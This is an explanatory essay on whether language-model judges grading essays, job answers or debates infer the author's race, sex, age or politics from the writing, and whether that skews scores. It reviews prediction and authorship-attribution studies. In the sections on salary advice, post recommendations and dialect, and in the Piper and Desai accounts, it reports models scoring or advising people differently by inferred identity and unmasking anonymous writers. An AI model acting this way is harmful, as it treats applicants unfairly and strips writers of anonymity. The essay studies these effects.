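# Do language models judge a text without judging its author? Inference of identity and politics from writing

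## The claim that a text-only judge is blind to the author

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text and can then produce and evaluate text. Schools, employers and AI developers now use LLMs to judge essays, job applications and other models' answers. The LLM reads the text and returns a score, a ranking or a choice between candidates. Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, which funds research on it, says the practice is attractive for its speed and scale, but lists fairness and bias among its problems.

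The usual remedy for bias in human judges is blind evaluation, in which somebody removes the author's name and any other stated identity before the judge reads the text. Exam boards do this with candidate numbers, and many academic journals hide authors from reviewers. Developers also use blind evaluation with models. LLM Council, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in November 2025, has several models answer a question and then "review and rank each other's work" (Karpathy, quoted in the Language Log post *LLM Council*, 2025). VentureBeat reports that each model receives the others' answers anonymized.

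A model that receives only text seems to be the fullest form of blind evaluation, because it has no access to the author's face or voice, or to their name if it has been removed. Whether it judges the writing without judging the writer depends on how much a text reveals about its author and how models use that information.

### The claim and the people who make it

The strongest version of the claim is that a model given only a text cannot mark it up or down because of who wrote it, unless somebody tells it who did. A human marker can see a face, hear an accent or recognize a pupil's handwriting, but the model has only the text. It has never met the author and gains nothing from the author's success or failure. On this view, anything the model reacts to must be in the text, which is exactly what it is supposed to judge.

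A judge that sees only the text is blind to the author in one sense. If S is the score, X the text and A the author, then P(S | X, A) = P(S | X), so the same text gets the same distribution of scores whoever wrote it. A teacher who knows the students can't guarantee this. But blind evaluation is meant to give equal scores to equally good texts, regardless of author. If Q is the quality the judge is supposed to measure, this requires P(S | Q, A) = P(S | Q). The first equation does not guarantee the second, because the text also contains identity cues, meaning anything in its topic, wording, dialect or style that carries information about the author. Two applicants who describe the same experience equally well will not use the same words, so their scores may differ even when the first equation holds.

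*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a November 2025 news release from the University of Zurich, comes close to claiming that a text-only judge is blind to the author. It describes an experiment with false source labels and reports that models gave biased judgments "only when" they had information about the source or author. To support the claim that models were unbiased without this information, the release reports that four models' evaluations matched more than 90% of the time when no source was given. This is good evidence that the models were consistent but weak evidence that they were neutral, because models that shared a bias would also agree. Models had also written all the statements, so there was no human author for the wording to reveal.

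Vendors of hiring software use this claim to sell their products. In *Blind Hiring Software* (2026), Laura Belfield, head of marketing at Sapia.ai, recommends the company's text-based chat interview because "there are no identifiers for a reviewer to react to". In the same guide, she warns that writing style remains after a company redacts a CV and still correlates with demographics, but she doesn't explain why this wouldn't also be true of answers typed into a chat window. The product's store page, SAP's *The original AI hiring platform that interviews every candidate*, calls the interview "blind" and promises an evaluation free of visual and audio signals. This is a much narrower promise, which any text-only interview can meet. The page also advertises that the software extracts personality traits from candidates' written answers, so those answers probably reveal other things about the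 candidates too.

EdExec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns* reports a more modest argument from Julia Polley, a Yorkshire headteacher whose school is trying out AI marking of mock exams. She argues that it reduces the bias that can arise when teachers know the pupils they assess. She is probably right, because the model doesn't know the pupils personally, and her argument does not depend on the model being unable to guess a pupil's background.

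The economist Robin Hanson makes a proposal that often sounds like this claim but is about the judge's reputation. *LLM-judged policy debates* begins with the complaint that experts are accused of political bias when they point out where conventional wisdom on policy conflicts with the details of their field. Hanson writes that models have learned most of those details and are, for now, "much less likely to be accused of political bias" for reacting to them. He would have two debaters and a model each state a position on a policy question. The debaters then submit analyses of perhaps 2,000 words that cite expert sources, and the model responds with its own analysis and a revised position. After three rounds, the model gives a verdict. Hanson does not say that the model would be blind to the debaters, and his draft has no step that hides their names. One commenter under the post disputes even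 that models are less likely to be accused of bias, saying that all sides already accuse them of it.

### Ad hominem bias and the fair use of a source

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes the ad hominem fallacy as using negative aspects of an arguer, or of the arguer's situation, against the view the arguer advances, and it lists three versions. In the abusive version, someone rejects Thompson's plan for the wetlands because the police once arrested her for hunting without a license. In the circumstantial version, someone dismisses a factory owner's pollution study as self-serving without looking at it. In the *tu quoque* ("you too") version, someone ignores a neighbour's advice to exercise because the neighbour never exercises.

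A judge shows ad hominem bias when its judgment of a text changes because of who wrote it, or who seems to have written it, and the author's identity has no bearing on the quality being judged. The bias can favour or disfavour the author, and it can rest on a mistaken guess about who the author is. Unlike an ad hominem argument, it doesn't have to be stated, since the judge can simply give a lower score. It can also occur when the judge doesn't consider the author relevant. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognize that it is irrelevant.

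Facts about an author sometimes do bear on whether a claim is true. *Is there a Case for Ad Hominem Arguments?* (Jason, 1984) distinguishes testimony from argument. If a witness says that a car was red, the claim rests on the witness's word, so evidence that the witness lies is evidence against it. For argument, Jason imagines a biased anti-nuclear campaigner who cites one study showing that nuclear plants are more dangerous than coal plants and another showing that coal can meet the demand for energy. The campaigner's bias is not evidence of what the studies found, which the listener can check by reading them.

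Jason was replying to the philosopher Lawrence Hinman, who held that a listener without independent evidence about the premises has to judge the reliability of the person offering them. On this point Hinman has the better case, and Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, supply the mathematics for it. They treat a message as evidence e for a hypothesis h and revise belief by Bayes' theorem, which in its odds form reads:

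P(h | e) / P(¬h | e) = [P(h) / P(¬h)] × [P(e | h) / P(e | ¬h)]

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the message is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. It depends on both the content of the message and the reliability of the source. If a listener starts at a probability of 0.4, a message that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true raises it to about 0.67. If the source would say the same thing either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.4. This is why medical advice should count for more from a doctor than from an anonymous blog, an example given by Hahn and colleagues.

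Once a reader has checked the premises and followed the reasoning, however, the author's reliability adds little evidence, and P(h | argument, author) is close to P(h | argument). The two are rarely equal, because an expert is also less likely to have overlooked a counterargument. A model judge without access to the cited studies is in the same position as Hinman's listener, because part of what it reads is testimony, even if it looks like argument. Whether a reaction to the author counts as bias therefore depends on the task. It does when the judge is grading an essay for clarity, since that requires only the text.

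### What must happen for the claim to fail

A model can show ad hominem bias on an unlabeled text only if three conditions hold. It must be able to infer something about the author from the writing. It must make that inference without being asked, when its instructions mention only quality. And the inference must change its judgment.

There is little doubt that language models can infer who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models outright who had written a text, and the best model named the reviewer behind more than half of a large set of anonymous, unpublished peer reviews. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) calls the inference of author attributes from text well established, although it is a case study of six frontier models that got authors' ages wrong. Such errors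 do not protect writers, because a judge that wrongly takes a writer for a teenager can still grade the text as a teenager's.

A model that can infer things about an author when asked doesn't necessarily do so when grading. But the way models learn gives a reason to expect it. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, a model reads text and adjusts itself to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Writers differ in their habits, so the best forecast is a weighted average over possible writers: P(next word | text so far) is the sum, over writers, of P(next word | writer, text so far) × P(writer | text so far). Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all writers drop the -s from verbs like "comes" half of the time, and the other half do so once in a hundred times. Without any information about the writer, a model should give a dropped -s a probability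 of about 26%. If the opening lines make it 95% likely that the writer belongs to the first group, the probability should be about 48%. Training rewards this adjustment for every later verb and every other habit that differs between writers, without anyone programming in a concept of authorship. Consistent with this account, Desai and colleagues found that a model's accuracy at naming an author depended on how much of that author's writing was in its pretraining data. But the account explains only why a model would keep track of the writer while predicting text. Experiments are needed to establish whether a model instructed to grade uses the same information.

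*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that markers of race, gender and age in a user's writing shifted models' answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and job salaries. For example, the models recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants. The writers in that study were asking for advice, which is a somewhat different situation from having a text scored. The shifts alone also do not show how the wording changed the answers.

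### Three routes to a biased score

For example, an employer might ask applicants for a warehouse job how they handle a late delivery. One applicant answers in Standard American English (SAE): "When the truck comes late, I call the manager and move two people to the dock, and we are usually finished by nine." Another answers in African American English (AAE): "When the truck come late, I call the manager and move two people to the dock, and we be finished by nine." In AAE, "come" needs no -s here, and "be" marks a habitual event, so "usually" is unnecessary. The answers form a matched pair because they have the same meaning and differ only in dialect.

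To test the effect of a stated label, the model scores the same SAE answer twice. Only a line above the answer differs, giving the applicant's race as White in one prompt and Black in the other. If the score changes, the label caused the change, because the answer is identical. Labels can also be much less conspicuous. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that labels in filenames were enough to bias model judges.

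Suppose we remove the label and submit both dialects. If the model infers identity, it concludes from "we be finished" that the writer is probably Black, and whatever its training text associates with Black workers affects its estimate of how well the writer would run a loading dock. This is ad hominem bias in the full sense, although nobody has told the model anything about the applicant.

The AAE answer could also lose points through a direct reaction to style. Perhaps the training text contained many low-scoring essays with verbs like "come", and the model learned to mark such verbs down as it would a spelling mistake, without inferring anything about the writer. Model judges do react to style in this way. Researchers at the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab found that some gave short answers lower scores than long ones of the same quality, and nobody attributes this to inferences about the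 author.

The outcome for the applicant is the same whether the judge infers race from dialect or reacts only to style, and Black applicants as a group would be harmed either way. But a judge that reacts only to style is literally blind to the author, though still unfair. The distinction also matters for fixing the problem, because an instruction to disregard race does not tell a model to stop penalizing grammar. A reaction to dialect is not always an error, because dialect would be relevant to a job writing formal letters in SAE, though not to one on a loading dock.

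A model judge may also mark down political writing because of its conclusion. The UIUC Conversational AI Lab (2026) reports that model judges scored a bare assertion above a well-crafted argument for the opposing view. A model can show this bias without inferring anything about the author. When a conservative's essay gets a low mark, the cause may be its thesis, its style, or the model's guess about the writer, and we can't tell which from a difference in average scores.

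### Which experiments bear on which step

Researchers have approached the question with several designs, and each leaves a different gap.

| Design | What the researcher does | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and identification tests | Asks the model for the author's traits or name | The model can infer the author | Whether it does so unasked, and whether scores move |
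| Label experiments | Changes the stated source and keeps the text | An identity, once supplied, changes the judgment | Whether the model would infer that identity from the text |
| Style experiments | Changes dialect or style and keeps the meaning | Identity cues change the judgment unasked | Whether an inferred person or the style itself is responsible |
| Conversation experiments | Lets the user's politics or background show in passing | The model adapts to an apparent identity unasked | Whether it treats a third party's text the same way |
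| Joint measurements | Records the model's guess and its score for the same text | Scores follow the guess | Whether the guess causes the score |

Findings from different rows cannot simply be added together. Even if separate experiments show that a model can name an author's party when asked and that it marks down texts labelled "Republican", the model may not infer the party unprompted while grading. Style experiments test inference and grading together on unlabelled text, which makes them the most direct challenge to the claim as Sapia.ai and UZH state it. However, they cannot distinguish the effect of an inferred identity from a penalty for the dialect itself. To separate the two, a researcher needs texts in which the dialect and the inferred identity don't match, such as an AAE answer whose author the model identifies as White, and has to check which of them the score follows.

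## Prediction tests: demographics and politics guessed from writing

In a prediction test, researchers start with texts by people whose age, sex, party or other attributes are known. They show a model a text, ask it to guess an attribute of the author, and count the correct answers.

The number of correct guesses means little without a comparison. Random guessing between two options is right half the time, but a model that always names the largest group can do better without reading the text. In a sample that is 79% White, it would be right about race 79% of the time. Researchers therefore compare models with this majority guess as well as with chance. Many also compare them with human readers, or with older classifiers, which are programs that learn a single task from thousands of labelled examples.

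### Personal attributes from Reddit comments

Computer scientists were guessing authors' age and gender from text long before LLMs existed, but they had to collect training data and build a classifier for each attribute. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed that a general-purpose model needs neither. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4, the best of the nine, was right 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% within its first three. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). In the researchers' example, a writer complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

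The 85.5% is less impressive than it may seem because it measures agreement with careful human readers, which is not quite the same as accuracy about the Reddit users. Staab and colleagues inferred the labels from the users' comments instead of asking the users, and tested the models only on labels they were fairly certain of. The test therefore left out any attribute that no human reader could work out. The score also can't show that GPT-4 is better than people at this, because people produced the labels. The labellers did have some help that the models lacked, since they could see which forum a comment came from and search the web in the hardest cases.

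The comments were also unusually revealing. Staab and colleagues took them only from 381 forums where users were likely to disclose personal details, and they gave about three-quarters of their labels one of the two lowest of five difficulty ratings. In one example with the lowest rating, the task is to identify the writer's education, and the writer mentions having a master's degree. This takes reading comprehension, but no inference from the way a person writes. But even after a commercial anonymizer had blanked out place names, GPT-4 guessed about 55% of locations correctly from the remaining text, down from about 86% with the original comments.

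A smaller test in the same paper has more reliable labels. PAN, an annual competition in text forensics, had collected 100 tweets from each of 3,000 authors of known gender, half men and half women. GPT-4, with no training on the task, correctly identified the gender of 90.2% of a sample of 1,900 authors. The best classifier in the 2018 competition had reached 82.2%. The two were tested on different samples, but an eight-point gap is large given that the competition's top three entries were within 1.2 points of one another.

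Later tests used newer models and other kinds of data. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok, clearly beat human readers at guessing twelve attributes. The profiles were synthetic and included images, so the test can't show how well the models would do with only a real person's writing. Researchers also have to check that a model uses the writing at all. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models guessed gender and politics about as well for suspended accounts as for active ones, which suggests that they relied on user names or pictures. *GraphProfiler* (2026) has a stricter design. It uses 93,591 real comments by 208 Reddit users, left after removing comments in which users directly disclosed their age or sex.

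### Political party from debates and forum comments

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can guess people's party from their writing, even on subjects such as cars or films, where few people mention it. The first set of texts comes from the debating website Debate.org, where 3,511 users had named their party in their profiles (1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats). These users had posted 22,265 arguments under 23 headings, from politics and religion to fashion.

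Reddit has no such profile field. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for users whose comments were popular in one of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and treated each as a supporter of that forum's party. After cleaning the data, they had 1,992 users. They removed everything these users had written in the two partisan forums and grouped each user's remaining writing by forum, so one "text" might be everything a user had recently written in a forum about guitars. To check the labels, five of the researchers guessed the party behind 50 comments from the partisan forums and were right 85% of the time on average.

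GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, then had to call each text Republican or Democratic and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues report the results as macro F1 scores. Take the Republicans first. Precision is the share of the texts labelled Republican that Republicans really wrote, and recall is the share of Republicans' texts that the model labels Republican. F1 combines them:

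F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two parties. It penalizes a model for giving the same answer too often. If Democrats wrote half of the texts and the model labels every text Democratic, its accuracy is 50%, but its F1 is 0.67 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans, so its macro F1 is 0.33. Random guessing gives about 0.5. When each party wrote half of the texts and the model mislabels as many Democrats as Republicans, macro F1 equals accuracy, so a score of 0.65 means that roughly 65% of the guesses are right.

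The older classifiers in the comparison had trained on four-fifths of the data. GPT-4o had seen no examples.

| Macro F1 | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single text, all topics | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o, single non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| Best older classifier, single non-political text | 0.612 | 0.579 |
| GPT-4o, single political text | 0.711 | 0.776 |
| Best older classifier, single political text | 0.623 | 0.659 |
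| GPT-4o, all of a user's non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o, all of a user's political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

From a single text, GPT-4o does better than chance but is wrong more than a third of the time. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.619 on Debate.org and only 0.534 on Reddit. On non-political texts, GPT-4o hardly improves on older classifiers, and on Debate.org the difference is not statistically significant. Its advantage is large only on political texts. This suggests that GPT-4o is much better than the older programs at interpreting political arguments, but only slightly better at detecting signs of party in other texts.

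The prompt's wording fits this reading. The model must say whether the user's "position" is closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party, which is a question about the text as much as about its author. Models are very good at judging the politics of a text. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B told left-leaning from right-leaning political statements with 98% accuracy on one set and 84.5% on another. Guessing the writer's party is harder, because people disagree with their own party on some things and a debater may defend a position they don't hold.

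Some topics revealed more about their writers than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o's score per user was 0.742 for arguments about religion, 0.698 for science and 0.687 for health, while sports, music, fashion and films revealed the least. The ranking on Reddit was similar, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two sites. Topics revealed more when their texts resembled political texts, and when the people who discussed them also discussed politics.

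Lee and colleagues also looked for revealing words by averaging GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts that contained a given word. The average was high for political words such as "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also for "Tesla" in forums about cars and "Taylor Swift" in forums about music. It was low for "penny" and "foods". Democrats use some of the high-scoring words, such as "Rivian" (a brand of electric car), far more than Republicans do. Both parties use "abortion" about equally often, so the model has to rely on what the writer says about it. The averages can't prove that any single word produced a guess, since a text that mentions Tesla may contain other clues.

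A thread filed under health can be about abortion law, so Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to find political-sounding texts under the non-political headings, and removed them for half of the users. GPT-4o's score per user then fell slightly on Debate.org, from 0.685 to 0.670, and more on Reddit, from 0.799 to 0.722. Some of the apparently non-political signal on Reddit therefore probably came from political texts under non-political headings.

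### Why more texts by one author help less than expected

The scores per user are higher because the model can pool its guesses. The simplest way is a majority vote. Suppose that the guess from each text has a 65% chance of being right, and that a user has written nine texts with independent errors. The vote is right if at least five of the nine guesses are right:

P(vote is right) = Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(9−k) ≈ 0.83

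Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts out of nine. Nine mediocre guesses make one fairly good one.

Combining real texts by one author improves accuracy less, because the errors are not independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of users are typical of their party and the model guesses correctly from 80% of their texts. The other 30% are atypical, like a Democrat who hunts and drives a pickup truck, and the model guesses correctly from only 30% of their texts. The average is 65% per text. A majority vote over nine texts is right for 98% of the typical users and 10% of the atypical ones, or 72% overall. More texts would not help, because the vote would become right for nearly all typical users and wrong for nearly all atypical ones, so accuracy would settle at 70%.

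In the filtered Reddit data, a majority vote across each user's texts raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.578 per text to 0.613 per user. Users had about 21 non-political texts each before the filter, and a majority vote of even eleven independent guesses at the per-text accuracy would be correct about 70% of the time. The gain may have been small because some users are atypical. The model may also lean towards one party whenever a text contains no clues, and so repeat the same error on every bland text by a supporter of the other party.

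Ignoring the bland texts works better. The 0.722 on the filtered data comes from a vote among only the texts on which GPT-4o reported its highest confidence for each user. On the full Reddit data, this method used 2.4 of the average user's 21 non-political texts. GPT-4o generally scored higher when it was more confident, from around 0.5, no better than chance, on the texts with the lowest confidence rating to above 0.8 on those with the highest.

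A model judge usually grades one essay or answer at a time, so the relevant scores are those for single texts. But the 0.6 score is an average over many texts that reveal almost nothing about the author's party and a few that reveal a great deal. If the model's guess about the author's party affects grades at all, it will mostly affect the grades of those few texts.

### Content cues and style cues

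Identity cues can be in what people write about or how they write. Content cues include topics, facts, opinions and the names of things, such as the hook turn or the Tesla. Style cues include spelling, grammar, punctuation, sentence length and dialect. Many texts contain both. In one sample comment that Staab and colleagues wrote to illustrate their data, sentences end with "la" and "leh", as in Singapore English, but the comment also mentions hawker centres and includes a wish that "we" were still part of Malaysia. A model that answers "Singapore" could have used any of these cues.

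The difference matters for blind evaluation because a judge normally compares answers to the same question. The two applicants for the warehouse job both write about a late truck, so the topic reveals nothing about either of them, and the only clues are style and small details. Reddit users, by contrast, choose their own forums, and that choice is itself a clue. Most of the evidence from Lee and colleagues concerns content, so it probably overstates what a model could learn about politics from exam scripts on photosynthesis.

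*SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to holding the topic constant. It gave models short podcast transcripts and asked whether two speakers shared a sex, an age group or an accent. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a model wrongly accepts mismatched pairs as often as it wrongly rejects matched ones. Chance is 0.5 and lower is better. When the two samples came from different episodes, GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 0.268 on accent and 0.377 on sex. When they came from the same episode, where people presumably talk about the same things, the rates rose to 0.350 and 0.437. Topic therefore contributed to GPT-5-mini's success, but some signal remained without it. Llama-3.3-70B did a little worse than GPT-5-mini on different episodes, but its error rates hardly changed when the samples came from the same episode (0.332 on accent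 and 0.422 on sex).

The accent test only separates North American speakers from everyone else, and Tsaprazlis and colleagues did not establish which features of the transcripts the models used. No model could reliably match age groups, but software had estimated the age labels from the speakers' voices, and human listeners agreed with those labels only 64% of the time.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* also compares answers to a single question, in this case an exam question about happiness answered by three people aged 17, 28 and 45. Six models had to match the answers to the writers' ages and sexes, with a one in three chance of guessing correctly. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%, but Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 scored between 23% and 35%. Those three usually attributed the teenager's formal, hedged answer to an adult. Without a list of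 ages to choose from, even Claude Fable 5 came close to the teenager's true age in only 26% of trials. The study uses three texts, picked because they run against stereotype, so its percentages don't measure how well models guess age in general. It does show that a style cue can mislead models, since several took the formality of a teenager writing for a teacher as a sign of maturity.

### Easy authors and old models

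Researchers have often tested political guesses on people whose politics are easy to guess. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, warned that published accuracies were nearly 30% higher than one could expect for ordinary Twitter users, because of how researchers chose their test users. The warning applies to the Reddit users in Lee and colleagues' study, whom fellow partisans had upvoted in a partisan forum. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these users are probably more willing than most people to show their alignment.

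The two-party label also makes the task easier. It leaves out everyone who supports neither party, and a model limited to answering "Republican" or "Democratic" cannot classify them correctly. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2017) instead asked Twitter users to place themselves on a seven-point scale, which also identifies moderates.

A better sample gives much weaker results. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey. About a third of these people were independents or supported a smaller party. From single posts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed the author's ideology correctly 35% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common of the five categories. On gender it reached 69%, against 54% for the majority guess. On race it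 only matched the majority guess of 79%, and it correctly identified just 17% of Black authors. It did no better than the majority guess on the other six attributes. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly declined to answer. The posts average 92 characters and give a model far less evidence than an essay would, so the low scores may reflect the length of the texts as much as the choice of authors.

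These studies may also understate what current models can infer, because some of the models tested are old. *GraphProfiler* appeared in September 2026 but used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Claude Fable 5 did far better than GPT-4o on the happiness question, but three texts are too few to establish a trend, and Grok 4.5, a recent model, did no better than chance. However, Desai and colleagues found that the best current models can often name the author of a text, and identifying the author usually reveals their sex and profession. Lee and colleagues' figures therefore probably understate what the best models can now infer, at least about people who have published a lot.

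### Guessing when nobody has asked

Every test so far asks the model to guess. Lee and colleagues' prompt requires an answer, so the model must pick a party even for someone who has written only about guitar strings. *DAIQ* (2025) reverses the scoring. Its questions contain no demographic information, and it counts any inference about the person asking as a mistake. But its prompt also asks for an inference, unlike an instruction to grade an essay for clarity.

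Researchers can test whether a model picks up information about an author unasked by examining its internal state. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) examines the recurrent state of a Qwen model, a set of numbers the model updates as it processes text. The researchers took 8,192 of these numbers, less than 0.2% of the state, for each of 300 synthetic authors and trained a predictor on them without access to the text. Its age estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. It also did better on sex, education and relationship status than always guessing the most common category.

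The model's internal state thus contains information about the author. This is only weak evidence that the model has guessed anything about them, because a state that preserves much of a text will also preserve whatever the text reveals. A list of word counts could also be used to predict an author's age to some extent, even though a list doesn't make guesses. To show that a grade depends on the information, a researcher would have to change that information inside the model and check whether the grade changes.

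Poor guesses about authors don't rule out bias either. In their main experiment, Pagan and colleagues had the same three models recommend ten of every hundred posts from the text alone. All three chose posts by Black authors slightly less often than other posts, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. The difference was no longer significant for GPT-4o Mini and Gemini once the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, so a preference for certain kinds of post may explain it. The difference remained for Claude, although Claude could seldom identify a Black author when asked. Pagan and colleagues point out that what a model can report about an author may differ from what it encodes or uses.

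## Identification tests: naming the individual author

Authorship attribution means naming the individual who wrote a text, or matching two texts to one writer. It is harder than guessing a writer's sex or party because there are millions of possible answers. But a correct name gives a model more information that could affect its judgment, since it may have learned a great deal about that person's politics, employer and reputation.

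### Kelsey Piper's test

The journalist Kelsey Piper tests new models by pasting in her unpublished writing and asking who wrote it. In April 2026 she tried this with Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and reported the results in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026).

| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a political column (125 words) | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
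| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | Not reported |

Piper acknowledges that the column is the least surprising success, because she has published many columns and few people write them. But she had never published a film review, and a week earlier the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, had attributed the same review to Elizabeth Sandifer. The application essay describes a policy debate, which may have helped the model identify her.

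Piper also checked whether Claude was getting her name from her account. She used incognito mode with the memory feature off, then had a friend repeat the tests on his own computer, then sent a text through the API, the interface that programmers use. Claude still named her. These checks make a leak from her account very unlikely, but they can't show which features of the texts Claude used to identify her.

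Claude failed on texts by friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names, but its wrong answers were often close. Given messages that one friend had posted in a private chat channel, it named two other members, one of them Piper. It also mistook another friend for someone else in their circle. Piper attributes this to friends picking up writing habits from one another.

### Replications and failures

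Other writers soon repeated the test. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel and from a shorter passage of a eulogy for her mother. Claude also identified the journalist Tom Chivers from a passage in his 2019 book, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). That is weaker evidence, because Claude may have been trained on the book and recalled its author.

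The most surprising replication is by Stevens, a blogger who calls himself one of the internet's most minor personalities. *Claude knows who you are* reports that Claude reliably named him from two new paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had hardly ever mentioned online. When he asked Claude directly what it knew about him, it denied knowing anything. His request told Claude that it had identified him before, which invites a guess, but the request alone did not get Claude to name him.

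Other bloggers had mixed results. One had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes depended on topic. Another found that three models recognized him from recent paragraphs but not from any of four college application drafts he wrote in 2003. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, users reported that it refused more often and failed to name at least one person whom Opus 4.7 had identified.

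A model's failure to name someone does not always mean that it lacks the ability. Desai and colleagues, who tested later models systematically, found that Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but declined only 14 through the API. Results also varied between runs. In five runs on the same comments, Fable 5.2 was right every time for 25% of them, wrong every time for 63%, and right only some of the time for the remaining 12% or so.

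Other text in the prompt can also affect the guess. A reader of Piper's article tried to replicate her results and at first got the wrong names, mostly those of writers listed in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Names elsewhere in a prompt could similarly affect a model judge's guess about the author.

### Are these writers typical?

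Piper, McArdle and Chivers all write for a living, and people are more likely to publicize a startling success than a failure. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* on gwern.net collects further reports under titles such as "Claude-4.7-Opus Can Truesight Linch", but nobody knows how many people tried the same thing, failed and didn't post about it.

Another reader of Piper's article suggested that Claude guesses Piper because she is known for asking models to identify her. Her earlier posts about this may be in Claude's training data, so a request to name an author could itself make her a more likely guess. Claude would then need less evidence from the text to name her.

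Suppose the odds that Piper wrote a text are one to a million before the model reads it (the numbers here are invented). For the odds to become even, she must be a million times more likely than someone else to write that text. If the request to guess raises the starting odds to one to a thousand, she need only be a thousand times more likely to write it. Higher starting odds could explain why Claude attributed her friend's messages to her, but so could shared writing habits.

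The test by Desai and colleagues largely answers both objections. It used 15,136 unpublished peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Few of them can be known for asking chatbots to identify them. Without web search or a list of candidates, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 55% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 49%, Gemini 4 Argon in 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 5%.

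Most people are less exposed than these researchers, who publish regularly in one field. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 found the username behind 31% of comments of at least 200 words, mostly from technical and academic forums. The figure was 69% for users with more than 500 posts and comments in the forum over a year, and 2% for those with none. Very active users also wrote more of the comments in the sample, so the model identified only 26% of the 860 users even once. In a test on short stories and novel excerpts, it named the author of every text by a writer with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, and of 4% of texts by writers without a profile there.

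Desai and colleagues also gave models each person's name alone and asked them to rate how well they knew that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the author of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and of none by people it rated 0. Cases like Stevens's, in which a model names someone it reports not knowing, are therefore possible but rare. More computation helps a model identify people it knows slightly. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest.

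However, the models in these tests were all asked to guess, as in the prediction tests. Piper writes that Claude now recognizes who it is talking to within a few exchanges, but in her tests she asked it to name the author. Desai and colleagues told models to answer even when unsure.

### Style, topic and biography

A model can name an author correctly without recognizing their style. Reviewers usually review papers in their own field, so the subject of a review narrows the list of possible authors, and some reviewers cite their own work. Desai and colleagues found such citations in only 106 of 1,559 published journal reviews, but Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of those 106 reviews and 17% of the rest.

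One test measured the effect of topic by giving Opus 5.5 keywords from 34 new papers on language technology and asking for two researchers who work on the problem. The model named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to say who wrote it, it was right for 76% of the papers. The full text therefore contains more clues than the topic alone, but these may be details of the research as well as habits of writing.

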